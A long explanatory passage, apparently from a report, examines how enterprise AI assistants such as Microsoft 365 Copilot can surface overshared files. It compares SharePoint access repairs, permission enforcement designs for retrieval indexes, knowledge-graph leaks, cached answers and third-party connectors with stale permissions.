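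Microsoft has moved towards its critics' position for new files. In October 2026 it began rolling out a single "hero link" for each file and folder, which by default works only for people a user has added. Users can still widen access where company policy allows, and links created under the old system keep working. However, the expiry policies that organisations can set for older links don't apply to hero links.

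### Repairs that change access

In an access review, the people who run a site decide who should be able to open it. Administrators begin with a report on permissions across the organisation. According to Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report*, the first report can take five days, and administrators can run another every 30 days. The report ranks sites by the number of people with access, but granting access to "Everyone except external users" doesn't automatically raise that number, because Microsoft counts it as potential exposure until people use it. The site with the restructuring plan could therefore appear near the bottom of the ranking, with a handful of users, while every employee is able to open it. To find such sites, administrators need to check the downloadable version, which has a separate column for company-wide permissions.

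The administrator then sends a review request to the site's owner. According to Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports*, owners can best judge access, and compliance rules prevent administrators from seeing details of individual files. Microsoft has since partly relaxed this restriction. *New report on Everyone except external users* describes a report, introduced in August 2026, that lists individual items open to company-wide groups.

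The owner sees which groups and links give access, removes those that aren't needed and marks the review as complete. This is the only one of Microsoft's repairs that involves asking someone about intended access, and it depends entirely on that person's work. If the owner clicks "Complete review" without changing anything, access stays the same. If the owner never answers, the request stays pending, and if the site has no valid owner's address, the request fails. CoreView found that 46% of organisations struggle to get employees to complete access reviews.

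Site-level access restriction, which Microsoft also calls Restricted Access Control, is quicker. An administrator names up to ten groups, and nobody outside them can open the site's content, even with an old permission or sharing link. Membership doesn't grant access by itself. Microsoft requires a user to have permission to the content and to belong to one of the groups as well. If P is the set of people with permission and R is the set of people in the chosen groups, those who can open a file are:

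P ∩ R

If R contains only Ana and Chloe, Ben can no longer open the plan, however many routes he had to it before, and nobody has to find and remove each one. But the restriction covers the whole site. If the site also holds the canteen menu and the holiday calendar, the company would do better to move the plan elsewhere.

People with direct permission to a restricted file could previously see it in search results even though they could not open it. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that Microsoft 365 search would enforce the restriction too. A separate control for OneDrive, the storage space for each employee's own files, shows why organisations still need to check separately who can open a file and who can see it in search. An organisation can limit the use of OneDrive to members of one security group. Microsoft's *Restrict OneDrive access by security group* warns that people outside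 the group can't open the files but may still see them in organisation-wide search and Copilot if they had permission before the rule took effect.

### Repairs that only hide files

Restricted Content Discovery hides a site from both organisation-wide search and Copilot. If the company applies it to the site with the plan, Ben's assistant will no longer find the plan. Ben can still open the plan by browsing to the site or searching within it, and he can ask Copilot to summarise the plan once it's open in Word. Ana and Chloe also lose the ability to search the site through their assistants.

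Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers, since Copilot has less material to work from. On sites with more than 500,000 items, a change to the setting can take over a week to reach search and Copilot. The setting also exempted files a user had recently viewed, edited or shared, but Microsoft began closing this gap in July 2026, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026).

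Restricted SharePoint Search instead limits organisation-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 sites chosen by administrators. Users can still find files from sites they visit often, files that others have shared with them directly and files they have used, up to a total of 2,000 items. CIAOPS's *Restricted SharePoint Search Is Not the Fix You Think It Is* (2026), a post on another administrators' blog, calls the result "a curtain", not a security boundary.

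Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) says that the feature will stop working after 31 January 2027, that Microsoft won't transfer customers' settings to its replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, and that hidden content may become discoverable again if administrators do nothing. A company that hid its unreviewed sites in 2024 and never fixed their permissions could be oversharing their content again on 1 February. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, says that moving to the replacement may require additional licences, although organisations with even one Copilot licence already have the necessary tools.

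| Repair | Who can open the file afterwards? | Can Copilot still find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access review | Fewer people, if the owner removes access | Only for people who keep access |
| Site-level access restriction | Only people with permission who are also in a chosen group | Only for those people |
| OneDrive restriction by security group | Only people with permission who are also in the chosen group | Possibly also for others who already had permission |
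| Restricted Content Discovery | The same people as before | Not through its searches, but users can open the file and ask about it |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | The same people as before | Only on listed sites, or if the user has a recent or direct connection to the file |

### Microsoft's blueprint

Hiding a site can still be a sensible first step, because it is much faster than finding out who should have access. Microsoft's oversharing blueprint, a deployment plan published in December 2024, uses both approaches. In an optional pilot, a company lets a small group of employees use Copilot on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. It then extends Copilot to everyone while it repairs permissions and protects sensitive content. In the last phase, "Operate", the company keeps monitoring for problems and correcting them.

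In a newer version of its guidance, Microsoft tells administrators to first identify risky sites and hide them from Copilot, then confirm in the audit logs that the restricted content no longer appears, fix the permissions, and finally remove the temporary protections. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends a similar process but a more cautious start, with a few licences and every doubtful site hidden until there is a business reason to open it. It argues that users will be slow to trust an assistant again after a leak.

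The blueprint is weak at finding overshared files on quiet sites. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, explains that Microsoft's default risk assessment runs weekly on an organisation's 100 most active SharePoint sites, where employees are most likely to have noticed a misplaced file already. An administrator has to set up a custom assessment to include the quiet sites that obscurity used to protect, like the one with the restructuring plan.

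Microsoft's timetable is also optimistic. In *Copilot Oversharing Guidance Community Call* (2025), an invitation to business partners, Microsoft says that controlling oversharing can sometimes allow deployment to a whole organisation in two to four weeks. The first permissions report may take five days, and hiding a very large site may take more than a week. A company could plausibly hide its worst sites in a month, but it seems unlikely to get hundreds of owners to review their permissions in that time, given how many organisations put such reviews off. The danger is that the company deploys on schedule anyway and the sites' temporary hiding becomes permanent.

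Even a finished clean-up doesn't stay finished. Microsoft recommends repeating the assessment because employees keep creating files, joining groups and sharing links.

### Checking whether a repair worked

The most direct check is for an administrator to create a test account with the group memberships of Ben, who shouldn't have the material, and ask the assistant the kinds of questions he would ask. The administrator should also use the account to try to open the file directly. This should fail if the company used site-level access restriction, but it will succeed if the company used Restricted Content Discovery, because Ben's permission is still there.

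An empty answer from the assistant is weak evidence that a repair worked. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros shows Copilot finding nothing interesting about salaries as an example of a good result, but Copilot might also have ranked the salary file too low, or the model might have left it out of the answer. A planted marker document helps to distinguish these cases. The administrator puts a harmless file containing an invented project name that appears nowhere else on the restricted site, then asks about it from two test accounts, one with Chloe's permissions and one with Ben's. After an access restriction, only the account with Chloe's permissions should find the marker. If neither account finds it, the index may not have processed the file yet, and the result can't be used to judge Ben's permissions. After Restricted Content Discovery, neither account should find the marker, so the administrator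 needs to confirm that Copilot could find it before the change.

A new test account also hasn't opened the sharing links that Ben has opened over the years, so it may miss files that his assistant can reach. The administrator can reproduce some of these links, but real use will always include routes that nobody thought to test.

Audit logs cover real use of the assistant. Microsoft's tools let administrators review Copilot prompts and responses, and a separate report lists people denied access under site-level restrictions. Unlike the restructuring plan, a marker document would stand out in the logs because nobody has a work reason to receive one, so an administrator can treat every appearance as a warning. This only works if someone monitors the logs, and in Syskit's survey 99% of organisations had audit logging switched on but only 27% actively reviewed the logs with alerts.

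Suppose the tests find no leaks at all. That still leaves room for a leak rate above zero, and the number of tests determines how much room. If each test has the same probability p of revealing a leak, and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing none in n tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the leak rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 leaks a day at 10,000 questions a day. The company would need about 60,000 clean tests to rule out the rate in the earlier example, where one question in 20,000 brought up the restructuring plan.

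The calculation also requires a random sample of the questions and users that the company cares about, not 300 versions of one question from one test account. If that account can't open the restructuring plan, all 300 attempts will fail for the same reason, and the company will learn nothing about the other 1,999 employees. The company doesn't need to sample permissions, because software can list everyone who can open a particular file. Chloe could check the plan's list to see whether it includes anyone besides Ana and herself.

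## How can a search index enforce permissions?

Chloe can check who may open one document by reading its list. An index may hold millions of passages, and the assistant has perhaps a second to work out which of them Ben may receive. The rule itself is short. Let S(u) be the set containing user u and every group that u belongs to, and let ACL(d) be the access control list of the document that passage d came from. The passage may enter the language model's context for u only if the two sets share at least one member:

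ACL(d) ∩ S(u) ≠ ∅

For Ben, S(u) might be {Ben, Sales, Everyone except external users}. If the ACL on the salary table is {HR, Finance leads}, its intersection with S(u) is empty, so the search excludes the table's rows. The ACL on the restructuring plan includes "Everyone except external users", and that one shared entry is enough for the search to include the plan.

SharePoint's site-level access restriction requires users to belong to one of a set of chosen groups, in addition to having permission under the ACL. The index therefore has to store the list of those groups and check it separately. An index that copied only the ACL would return content to users whom the restriction blocks.

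The rule does not depend on what the user asked. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for a permission gate inside document search, adopts this as a principle. The gate never reads the text of the request, so no wording can change its decision. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post, likewise argues that authorisation should be deterministic and sit outside the language model. There is only a little evidence on using AI to decide permissions instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 studies of defences for retrieval-augmented generation, including one of ARBITER, a filter that uses AI to judge what each role may see. Over 389 queries, ARBITER reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

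Developers can apply the permission rule before or after the relevance search, build separate indexes, or check permissions with the source system at the last moment. The choice affects both how well the salary table is protected and how often Ben gets a useful answer.

### Checking after the search

In post-filtering, the software finds the k passages closest to the question across the whole index, looks up the ACL of each, drops those that fail the rule and passes the rest to the model. This is easy to add to an existing search and needs only one copy of the index. If the check works, no forbidden passage reaches the model.

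The trouble is how little may be left. Suppose Ben may read 2% of the passages, and permission is independent of relevance. The top 10 then contain 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 readable passages on average. The probability that the filter removes all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

On about four questions in five, the assistant would receive no passages it could use, even if the index held dozens of relevant ones that Ben may read. To get ten readable passages on average, the software has to fetch 10 / 0.02 = 500. Because the number varies from question to question, Ben would still get fewer than ten about 46% of the time. To get at least ten on 95% of questions, the software has to fetch roughly 780.

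Permission and relevance are rarely independent in a company. Ben mostly asks about sales and can open most sales documents, so six or seven of his top ten results might pass the permission filter. If he asks what his colleagues earn, the closest passages are rows of the salary table, which he can't open, so fetching 500 passages may not help much. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this effect by comparing the share of passages near the question that pass the filter with the share that pass in the whole index.

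Liu and colleagues conclude that checking permissions late is much riskier than checking them early. They cite a study by Namboothiri in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts material handled earlier in the pipeline, because a working filter would keep it away from the model that writes the answer. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises the same study as arguing that authorisation must come before any learned component. A reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, is one such component. If another company hosts the reranker, every question about pay could send rows of the salary table to that company, even though Ben never sees them.

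Liu and colleagues instead favour row-level security, a rule that a database applies to every query on a table. In one study they cite, it cut leakage between tenants (customers sharing one system) from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. By the previous section's formula for clean tests, zero leaks in 1,000 queries is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so that test alone can't establish the improvement. A better reason to trust row-level security is that it doesn't rely on the application's developers remembering to add the filter.

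Yet row-level security can run after the vector search. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) uses PostgreSQL's version as its example of this post-filtering, and finds it slow because of that order. It is still safe, because the database checks permissions before anything outside it handles the text. But when the check comes after the search, Ben may not get ten good passages.

### Checking before the search

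In pre-filtering, the software first finds the passages that the rule allows Ben to read, then searches only those for the ones closest to his question. If it compares the question with every permitted passage, it returns the ten closest passages that Ben may read.

Such an exhaustive search is practical for Ben. If he has permission to read 200,000 of the 10 million passages in an index, a computer can compare that many vectors quickly. Chloe might have permission to read 40%, which would mean 4 million comparisons for each question. Large indexes therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which looks at only a small part of the index and misses some of the closest passages. Filters make those misses more frequent.

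A widely used method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each passage to a few similar ones, forming a graph. The search starts at an entry point and moves repeatedly to linked passages that are closer to the question, keeping a shortlist of the best so far. It stops when the shortlist no longer improves. If the software applies Ben's filter by removing forbidden passages from the graph, most of the paths disappear too. A passage with 16 links would have 0.32 permitted neighbours on average, and if permissions were independent of the links, 72% of permitted passages would have none. If the software instead keeps forbidden passages in the graph but doesn't return them, the search can move among them and stop before it reaches anything Ben may read.

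Amanbayev and colleagues measured the effect in three systems: the search library FAISS, the vector database Milvus, and pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to PostgreSQL. They searched up to 2.6 million vectors made from texts about films, using filters that let through between 50% and 0.03% of the items. Recall, the share of the true nearest permitted items that a search finds, generally fell as the filters narrowed, whether the system filtered before or after the search. With narrow filters, HNSW often did worse than IVFFlat, an older method that sorts vectors into clusters and scans the clusters nearest to the question, so it doesn't need a path from one permitted passage to the next.

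Milvus performed best because it can stop using the graph and compare the question with every permitted item when there are few of them. *EMA* (2026), which tests Milvus against a new filter-aware index, reports that Milvus switches when less than 3% of items pass the filter, so Ben, at 2%, would get an exact search. In pgvector, the component that chooses how to run a query often picked the approximate index when an exact scan would have given perfect recall in a similar time. A company using pgvector could therefore get worse answers than its hardware allows, without any error message.

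Other tests gave broadly similar results for narrow filters but differed on which methods handled them well. *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) tested numerical range filters, with each method tuned for 90% recall. Cluster-based methods were reliable, but HNSW with post-filtering often failed, as did ACORN, a variant of HNSW that builds filtering into the graph. ACORN did well, however, in one part of *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), where an item passed if it shared at least one label with the query. The ACL rule works the same way, so this result is probably the better guide to how ACORN would handle permissions. UNG, a competing method, lost both speed and recall on that test as the dataset grew.

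*Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) reports that most of the methods it covers performed consistently as the filter narrowed, which is more reassuring. But the narrowest filter in that experiment let through 20% of the items, ten times Ben's share, so the experiment didn't test a filter as narrow as his.

Some of the slowdown from filtering comes from current engineering. At 95% recall, the index that *EMA* introduces answered between 1.2 and 28 times as many queries per second as its fastest competitor, with filters that let through from 1% to 100% of items. It is less clear how far any of these results apply to company permissions. Amanbayev and colleagues tested filters based on thresholds for film ratings and review votes, which had almost nothing to do with the meaning of the text. Their tests can't show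 what happens when Ben asks about pay and isn't allowed to see any of the documents closest in meaning to his question.

A pre-filter with poor recall can miss a contract that Ben is allowed to read, though it doesn't leak anything. The assistant may then tell him there isn't one.

### Separate indexes

The company can also build one index per role, each containing everything that role may read. When Ben asks a question, the software searches the indexes for his roles, merges the results, removes duplicates and keeps the closest passages. The search has no forbidden passages to skip, so it is fast and its recall doesn't suffer. The salary table isn't in any of Ben's indexes, so a developer who forgets a filter can't expose it to him.

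Separate indexes take more storage because each document must be copied into every index whose readers may open it. Zhong and colleagues measure this as the total size of all the indexes divided by the size of the document collection. With one index each for Ana, Ben and Chloe, the company would store 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 documents instead of 6, or about 2.2 times as many. With one index for each of 2,000 employees, it would store 2,000 copies of the handbook.

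In one set of experiments, keeping one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Keeping one per user or per combination of roles took more than 50 times the storage of the per-role indexes and sped up searches by less than a factor of two. Roles are a better unit because companies have far fewer roles than employees, and role definitions tend to stay stable as people move in and out of them.

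HoneyBee, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, aims for a compromise between a shared index and separate indexes. An administrator sets a storage limit and a minimum recall. The software then divides the collection into overlapping parts, duplicating documents where this speeds up searches the most, and records which parts each combination of roles needs. Finding the best division is computationally intractable for large collections, so HoneyBee uses step-by-step improvements to find a good one. It was up to six times faster than row-level security on a shared index, with 1.4 times the storage. But one part can hold documents for several roles, so the software still has to filter inside it, and a forgotten filter could expose documents to users who lack permission to see them.

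Copies also make it harder to withdraw access. If Chloe restricts the restructuring plan, the software has to delete the plan's passages from the sales index, the marketing index and every other index that contains them. If it misses one, the people who use that index can still find the plan.

Separate indexes suit a software vendor with many customers much better. The customers share almost no documents, so separating them takes little extra storage, and a leak from one to another would be a disaster for the vendor. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) cites a warning from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that shared vector databases can leak between tenants when access control and partitioning are inadequate. Inside one company, a reasonable compromise might be a shared index for most documents and a separate one for HR's files, which few people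 need and nobody else should find.

### Asking the source system

The first three designs usually rely on permissions that the index copied earlier, and the copy can be out of date. A live check queries the system that currently controls access. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, part of the documentation for an open-source permission service, describes two ways to do it. The software can check whether the user may view each candidate document, or it can request a list of everything the user may read and keep only the candidates on that list. Either way, only the documents that pass the check go to the model.

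Checking permissions with the service at query time guarantees that access is current, as long as the service itself is up to date. If HR removes Ben from a group at 10:00, his question at 10:01 no longer brings up that group's files. A company that describes its permissions in OpenFGA but keeps its files in SharePoint has to keep the two in sync, or the service may check outdated permissions.

If each live check took 20 milliseconds, checking ten candidates in turn would add 0.2 seconds, and checking 500 would add 10 seconds. A live check on its own also has the same weakness as post-filtering, because the search can return ten passages that Ben isn't allowed to read. It works better to filter on the index's copied ACLs before the search, then check only the final ten passages live. The software should treat a check that gets no reply as a refusal, so the assistant becomes less useful whenever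 the permission service is down. The combination also delays new access. If someone shared a file with Ben five minutes ago and the index hasn't copied the change, the first filter removes the file before the live check.

The designs therefore respond differently to two ordinary mistakes:

| Design | A developer forgets the permission filter | The index's copy still lists access that Ben has lost |
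|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Ben's search covers the whole index | Ben still gets the document |
| Post-filtering | Ben's search covers the whole index | Ben still gets the document |
| One index per role | Ben's search covers only his roles' indexes | Ben gets it until the software deletes it from those indexes |
| Pre-filtering with a live check | The live check still removes forbidden passages | The live check removes it |

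### Passages without an owner

All four designs assume that each passage has the right access control list (ACL), but ACLs belong to whole documents, and the index stores passages. When software splits a 40-page report into 100 passages, it must give each one a copy of the report's ACL or a pointer to it. Copies make searches faster, but the system must update all 100 when the report's permissions change. Pointers require only one update but add a lookup to every search. If the splitting software loses the ACL, the safer default is to hide the passage from everyone, since treating it as open could expose restricted text.

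Nested groups cause similar trouble. Suppose Ben belongs to Sales North, which belongs to Sales, which belongs to Commercial. S(u) has to include all three groups, or Ben won't find some documents he is allowed to open. The software can look up these memberships when Ben asks his question. It can also replace each group with a list of its members when it builds the index, which simplifies the search but makes membership changes harder to handle. If Commercial can read 50,000 passages, adding or removing one employee requires 50,000 updates, and a missed removal leaves the old permission in place. Delays in these updates matter most when the index and the document system come from different vendors.

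The vectors need protection too, because researchers have trained models that reconstruct much of a passage from its vector. Liu and colleagues describe a study called *Ghost Vectors* in which deleted passages remained recoverable because the database had marked their vectors as deleted but kept them in its HNSW graph until someone rebuilt the index. An attacker would need the stored vectors, so Ben couldn't exploit this through the assistant, but an administrator or a thief with a copy of the index might.

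### Cached answers and summaries

An assistant also creates new text, which has no ACL unless the software gives it one. Suppose Chloe asks why costs rose in the third quarter, and the assistant answers from the sales forecast and the salary table, then caches the answer. Ben later asks the same question. If the cache matches questions by wording alone, he receives Chloe's answer, including the salary information, even if he can't open the salary table. The permission filter doesn't prevent this because it only applies to searches, and the assistant didn't run one for Ben.

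For a text that draws on documents d₁ to dₙ, the safe rule is that the reader must pass the check for every source:

ACL(dᵢ) ∩ S(u) ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to n

Ben may read the forecast but not the salary table, so the cache should not give him the answer. The software has to keep the sources' access lists separate and check the user against each one. Merging the lists would let anyone with access to one source read about all of them. Intersecting them entry by entry would wrongly exclude some users. If one source is open to Finance and the other to Managers, the lists share no entry, so Chloe would be refused even though she belongs to both groups and may read both documents.

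Under this rule, a summary of 200 documents is available only to people who can open all 200, even if the only confidential one contributed nothing. Checking permissions only for the cited sources could expose confidential content, because a model can use a passage without citing it. Generating a new summary for each reader avoids the problem but takes more computing time.

Some assistants save facts from conversations for later use, and these memories need permissions too. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* proposes attaching an audience to each one, based on who was present when the assistant recorded it. In its example, a fact from a private conversation with Alice doesn't enter a later conversation with Bob, while a fact from a group that included Bob does. This approach covers text that has no source document from which to inherit an ACL.

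### Following links in a knowledge graph

Some assistants combine vector search with a knowledge graph, which records the people, companies and projects that documents mention. The assistant finds a few passages by similarity, looks up the names in them, and then collects other passages that mention the same names. This helps with questions whose answers are spread over several documents. However, if the assistant checks permissions only on the first passages, it can then collect others that the user is not allowed to read.

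Suppose Ben asks about the customer contract. The vector search returns the contract, which he may read. The graph links the contract to Ana's disciplinary file because both name the colleague who negotiated the contract. If the software checks permissions only during the vector search, it follows that link and adds the file to Ben's context.

*Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) measured how often this happens. The main test used 1,000 invented documents from four tenants, and a user with limited clearance in one tenant's engineering department. Vector search with a permission filter leaked nothing. When the software also followed links in the graph without checking permissions again, it retrieved at least one unauthorised item for 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%). On average, 16 of the roughly 110 items in the context were unauthorised. Nobody had tampered with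 the documents or worded the questions to cause a leak.

The leaks occur because the graph gives names no permissions. A supplier or an employee can appear in documents belonging to several tenants, so the name belongs to no single tenant, and the software can step from it to any document that mentions it. Every leak took two steps, from a permitted passage to a name and from the name to a forbidden passage. Shared employees were the most common link that Thornton could classify. The link was something more ordinary, such as a date or a sum of money, in about half of the questions that caused leaks.

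The rate was 69.5% on 50,000 emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and 8.5% on annual reports that companies had filed with the US financial regulator. Thornton had to invent the permissions in both cases, by treating Enron's departments and the companies' industries as tenants and assigning levels of sensitivity by keyword or by section. The rates therefore show that real documents contain many such links, but not how often a deployed assistant leaks information.

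Repeating the permission check on everything the graph returns reduced leakage to zero on all three collections and added less than a millisecond. Zero leakage is almost guaranteed, because the check removes exactly the items Thornton counts as leaks. The effect on answer quality is more informative. The check also discards names, because they belong to no tenant. This shrank the context for ordinary questions in the main test from about 110 items to 56, still more than five times what vector search found alone.

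Enforcing permissions in the index depends on correct labels, and sources disagree about how many wrong labels it can tolerate. Thornton reports no leakage with up to 5% of sensitivity labels wrong, mainly because the tenant labels stayed correct. Liu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that such defences remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are corrupted. The more pessimistic reading is safer within a single company, where there may be no tenant boundary to prevent leakage when sensitivity labels are wrong.

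There is little other research to compare this with. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 56 papers on defences, but its discussion of authorisation covers only two methods, Thornton's and AC-RAG, which adds fine-grained authorisation to retrieved knowledge.

### Answers that no document contains

If Ben asks how many orders a customer has open, the assistant may have to query a database and count them. No passage contains the answer, so there is no ACL to check. Ahmed (2026) argues in *Beyond Document Retrieval* that the software must instead check, before running the query, whether the user may see this customer, this area of the business and these fields.

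Ahmed compared two agents on 21 questions about invented data, with users in four roles. One agent translated each question into a query and ran it, breaking the access policy seven times. The other checked the policy first, refused when the policy required it, and never broke it. The agents were equally accurate on the questions both answered. This shows that the checks can work, but 21 questions are too few to tell us much about how often they would fail in use.

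Even a perfect permission check on every document and field can't stop an assistant from inferring restricted information from documents the user is allowed to read. Suppose the company intentionally gives Ben access to his department's monthly cost reports. In August the sales team had eight people and a payroll of £41,000. In September it had nine people and a payroll of £46,500. When Ben asks why costs rose, the assistant subtracts one payroll from the other and tells him that the new colleague earns £5,500 a month, without using the salary table.

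The ACL rule can't prevent this because it tests each document separately, and the private fact appears only when someone combines two of them. Ben could have done the subtraction himself, but the assistant does it without his thinking of it, much as it found the restructuring plan without his looking for it. Security researchers call it mosaic disclosure when harmless pieces of information combine to reveal something sensitive.

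One remedy is to change the reports, for example by rounding the payroll figures or publishing them only for larger groups, but this makes them less useful to Ben's manager. Another is to track what each person has learned over a series of questions, which is difficult because Ben may have read the August report on paper. Xu and colleagues found that only 2 of the 56 defence papers addressed effects that build up over many queries. One of them, SEAL-Tag, combines evidence about personal information across a sequence of questions.

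### An exact check on a wrong list

Better engineering can close most of the other gaps, but it would not keep the restructuring plan from Ben, because the plan's ACL is wrong and every design described here would enforce it as written. A pre-filter would leave the plan among the documents he can search, an index for the sales role would contain a copy of it, and a live check would confirm that he may open it. An index with better recall would return the plan to him more often.

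## What changes when the assistant and the documents belong to different vendors?

Some companies keep their files in SharePoint but use an assistant from another vendor, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini Enterprise or Anthropic's Claude Enterprise. They link the two with a connector, software that lets the assistant read documents in another vendor's system. The assistant then has to follow the permissions held in that system.

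Microsoft's white paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* distinguishes two connector designs. A synced connector periodically copies documents, and the lists of who may open them, into the assistant vendor's own index. A federated connector leaves the documents in SharePoint and searches them there when a user asks a question. It sends a token that identifies the user with each search, and SharePoint returns only results that the user has permission to see.

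A synced connector needs much broader access, because it has to copy everyone's documents. OpenAI's SharePoint sync originally used the permissions of the administrator who set it up. According to the *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, OpenAI began asking customers in April 2026 to give the software its own permissions, so that the sync would not depend only on the files that administrator could see. Once the documents are copied, the assistant's vendor has to enforce their permissions itself.

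The vendor also has to match people across two systems. Office 365 for IT Pros' *ChatGPT Enterprise Connects to SharePoint Online* (2025) warned of possible mismatches because Microsoft 365 does not require an employee's sign-in name to match their email address. A combined index also exposes more material if it is stolen or a permission check fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software code, where an index of many repositories combines material that separate permissions were meant to keep apart.

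A synced index is faster than federated search and can rank a chat message against a SharePoint file on the same scale. A federated assistant depends on each source's own search and has to merge the results.

### How a stale copy keeps answering

Suppose the company uses a synced connector that runs every night at 2:00. On Monday at 10:00, Chloe notices that everyone can open the restructuring plan and restricts it to Ana and herself. At 10:05, Ben asks the assistant to help him plan next quarter. The assistant searches its own index, where the plan's ACL will still include "Everyone except external users" until the next sync at 2:00 on Tuesday. Ben therefore passes the check and gets an answer that mentions the merger. If he clicks on the source, SharePoint refuses to open it, but by then he has read the answer.

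With a federated connector, the 10:05 question goes to SharePoint, which applies the new permissions and returns nothing from the plan. But if Ben also asked it on Friday, that answer is still in his chat history. Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide* says Claude's connector doesn't cache files, but that the results it retrieves stay in stored chats.

If a synced connector updates permissions every T hours, and changes are equally likely at any time, its copy of the permissions is out of date for T/2 hours on average after each change. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 employees, the plan turned up once every two days. With a daily sync, it would turn up another 0.25 times on average after Chloe restricted it (0.5 times a day for half a day).

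Software agents can make requests much faster than employees. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time and keeps working after someone revokes its credentials. When the credentials stayed valid for 60 units, the agent performed 6,000 unauthorised operations. Checking the credentials every 23 units reduced this to 2,400, and checking them every 50 operations reduced it to 50. These totals follow directly from the agent's constant speed, but they show why a limit on the number of operations can protect a company better than a time limit.

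Microsoft's own products have had the same problem. Its Copilot connectors copy documents from other vendors' systems into Microsoft's index. A full crawl rereads the whole source, and an incremental crawl reads only what has changed. Microsoft's documentation for one connector states that incremental crawls don't handle deletions or permission changes, so the index could contain the latest version of a document with an old ACL. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) confirms that permissions used to update only in full crawls, by default about once a day for most connectors. More frequent permission updates became generally available in July 2026.

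Other vendors' documentation is less specific. Atlassian's *How Teamwork Graph connector permissions are kept in sync* says that when someone restricts a document in Google Drive or SharePoint, Atlassian's assistant Rovo will show it only to people who still have access, but it doesn't say how soon. Some permissions can't be copied accurately. The document management system Therefore lets administrators write permissions that depend on the current date, but its connector for Copilot works out permissions when it uploads a document, so it can't apply a date condition later. According to Therefore's *Copilot Connector Permissions*, the connector never grants access that depends on a date condition and always applies denials that do. This may hide a document from someone entitled to it, but that is safer than showing it to someone who isn't.

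OpenAI has since abandoned syncing. It ended individual users' synced connections in August 2026 and retired the administrator-managed version on 16 October. ChatGPT now reads SharePoint, Google Drive and Microsoft Teams live. OpenAI gave no reason in its release notes, and it was still extending sync to more customers in July.

Federated connectors can also rely on outdated information about an employee's device. Many companies allow access only from approved devices. According to Anthropic's guide, Microsoft keeps checking the device the employee used to connect Claude until they reconnect, even if they have switched to another one. Ben could connect from his work laptop and then ask questions from his own tablet. Rules based on location don't work either, because every request comes from Anthropic's servers. A company that allows access only from its own network blocks the connector for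 everyone.

### Microsoft's test of its competitors

The white paper includes a comparison of Copilot with three competitors, with results as of 18 May 2026. Microsoft gave each assistant the same prompt, "Summarize [file name]", with a link to a specific SharePoint file, and changed the file's permissions, labels or site settings. It used GPT-5.5 Thinking in ChatGPT, Opus 4.7 in Claude, and the automatic model setting in Copilot and Gemini. These are the results that differed most, along with the basic permission test:

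| Condition | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User can't open the file | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Labelled file, with a DLP rule to block Copilot | Blocked | Read the file | Read the file | Read the file |
| Encrypted file that the user can open | Read the file | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it |
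| Encrypted file, with a DLP rule to block Copilot | Blocked | Did not decrypt it | Did not decrypt it | Decrypted a "content preview" |
| Site-level access restriction that excludes the user | Said the file was not accessible | No access | No access | Gave a high-level summary from search metadata |

The first row is probably the most reliable, because Microsoft had no commercial reason to report that its competitors respected permissions. But for synced connectors, it shows only that the competitors respected the permissions as of the last sync. Microsoft did not report a test in which someone lost access shortly before asking a question, so its warning about stale permissions is based on how these connectors work rather than on a measured leak.

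Microsoft had set up the DLP rule to block processing by Copilot, so its failure to stop ChatGPT is not surprising. The result is still a useful warning, because a company with such a rule might assume that the rule protects its confidential contracts from every assistant.

Anthropic's guide claims that its connector's permissions "inherently respect" Microsoft 365 DLP policies. That may be true of rules that stop the user from opening a file in SharePoint, because the connector acts as the user, but it conflicts with Microsoft's result for rules that govern what an assistant may process. McDowell's *Extending Purview Into Enterprise Claude and Enterprise ChatGPT* supports Microsoft's result, reporting that the link between Claude and Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite, covers reporting and auditing but not labels or DLP.

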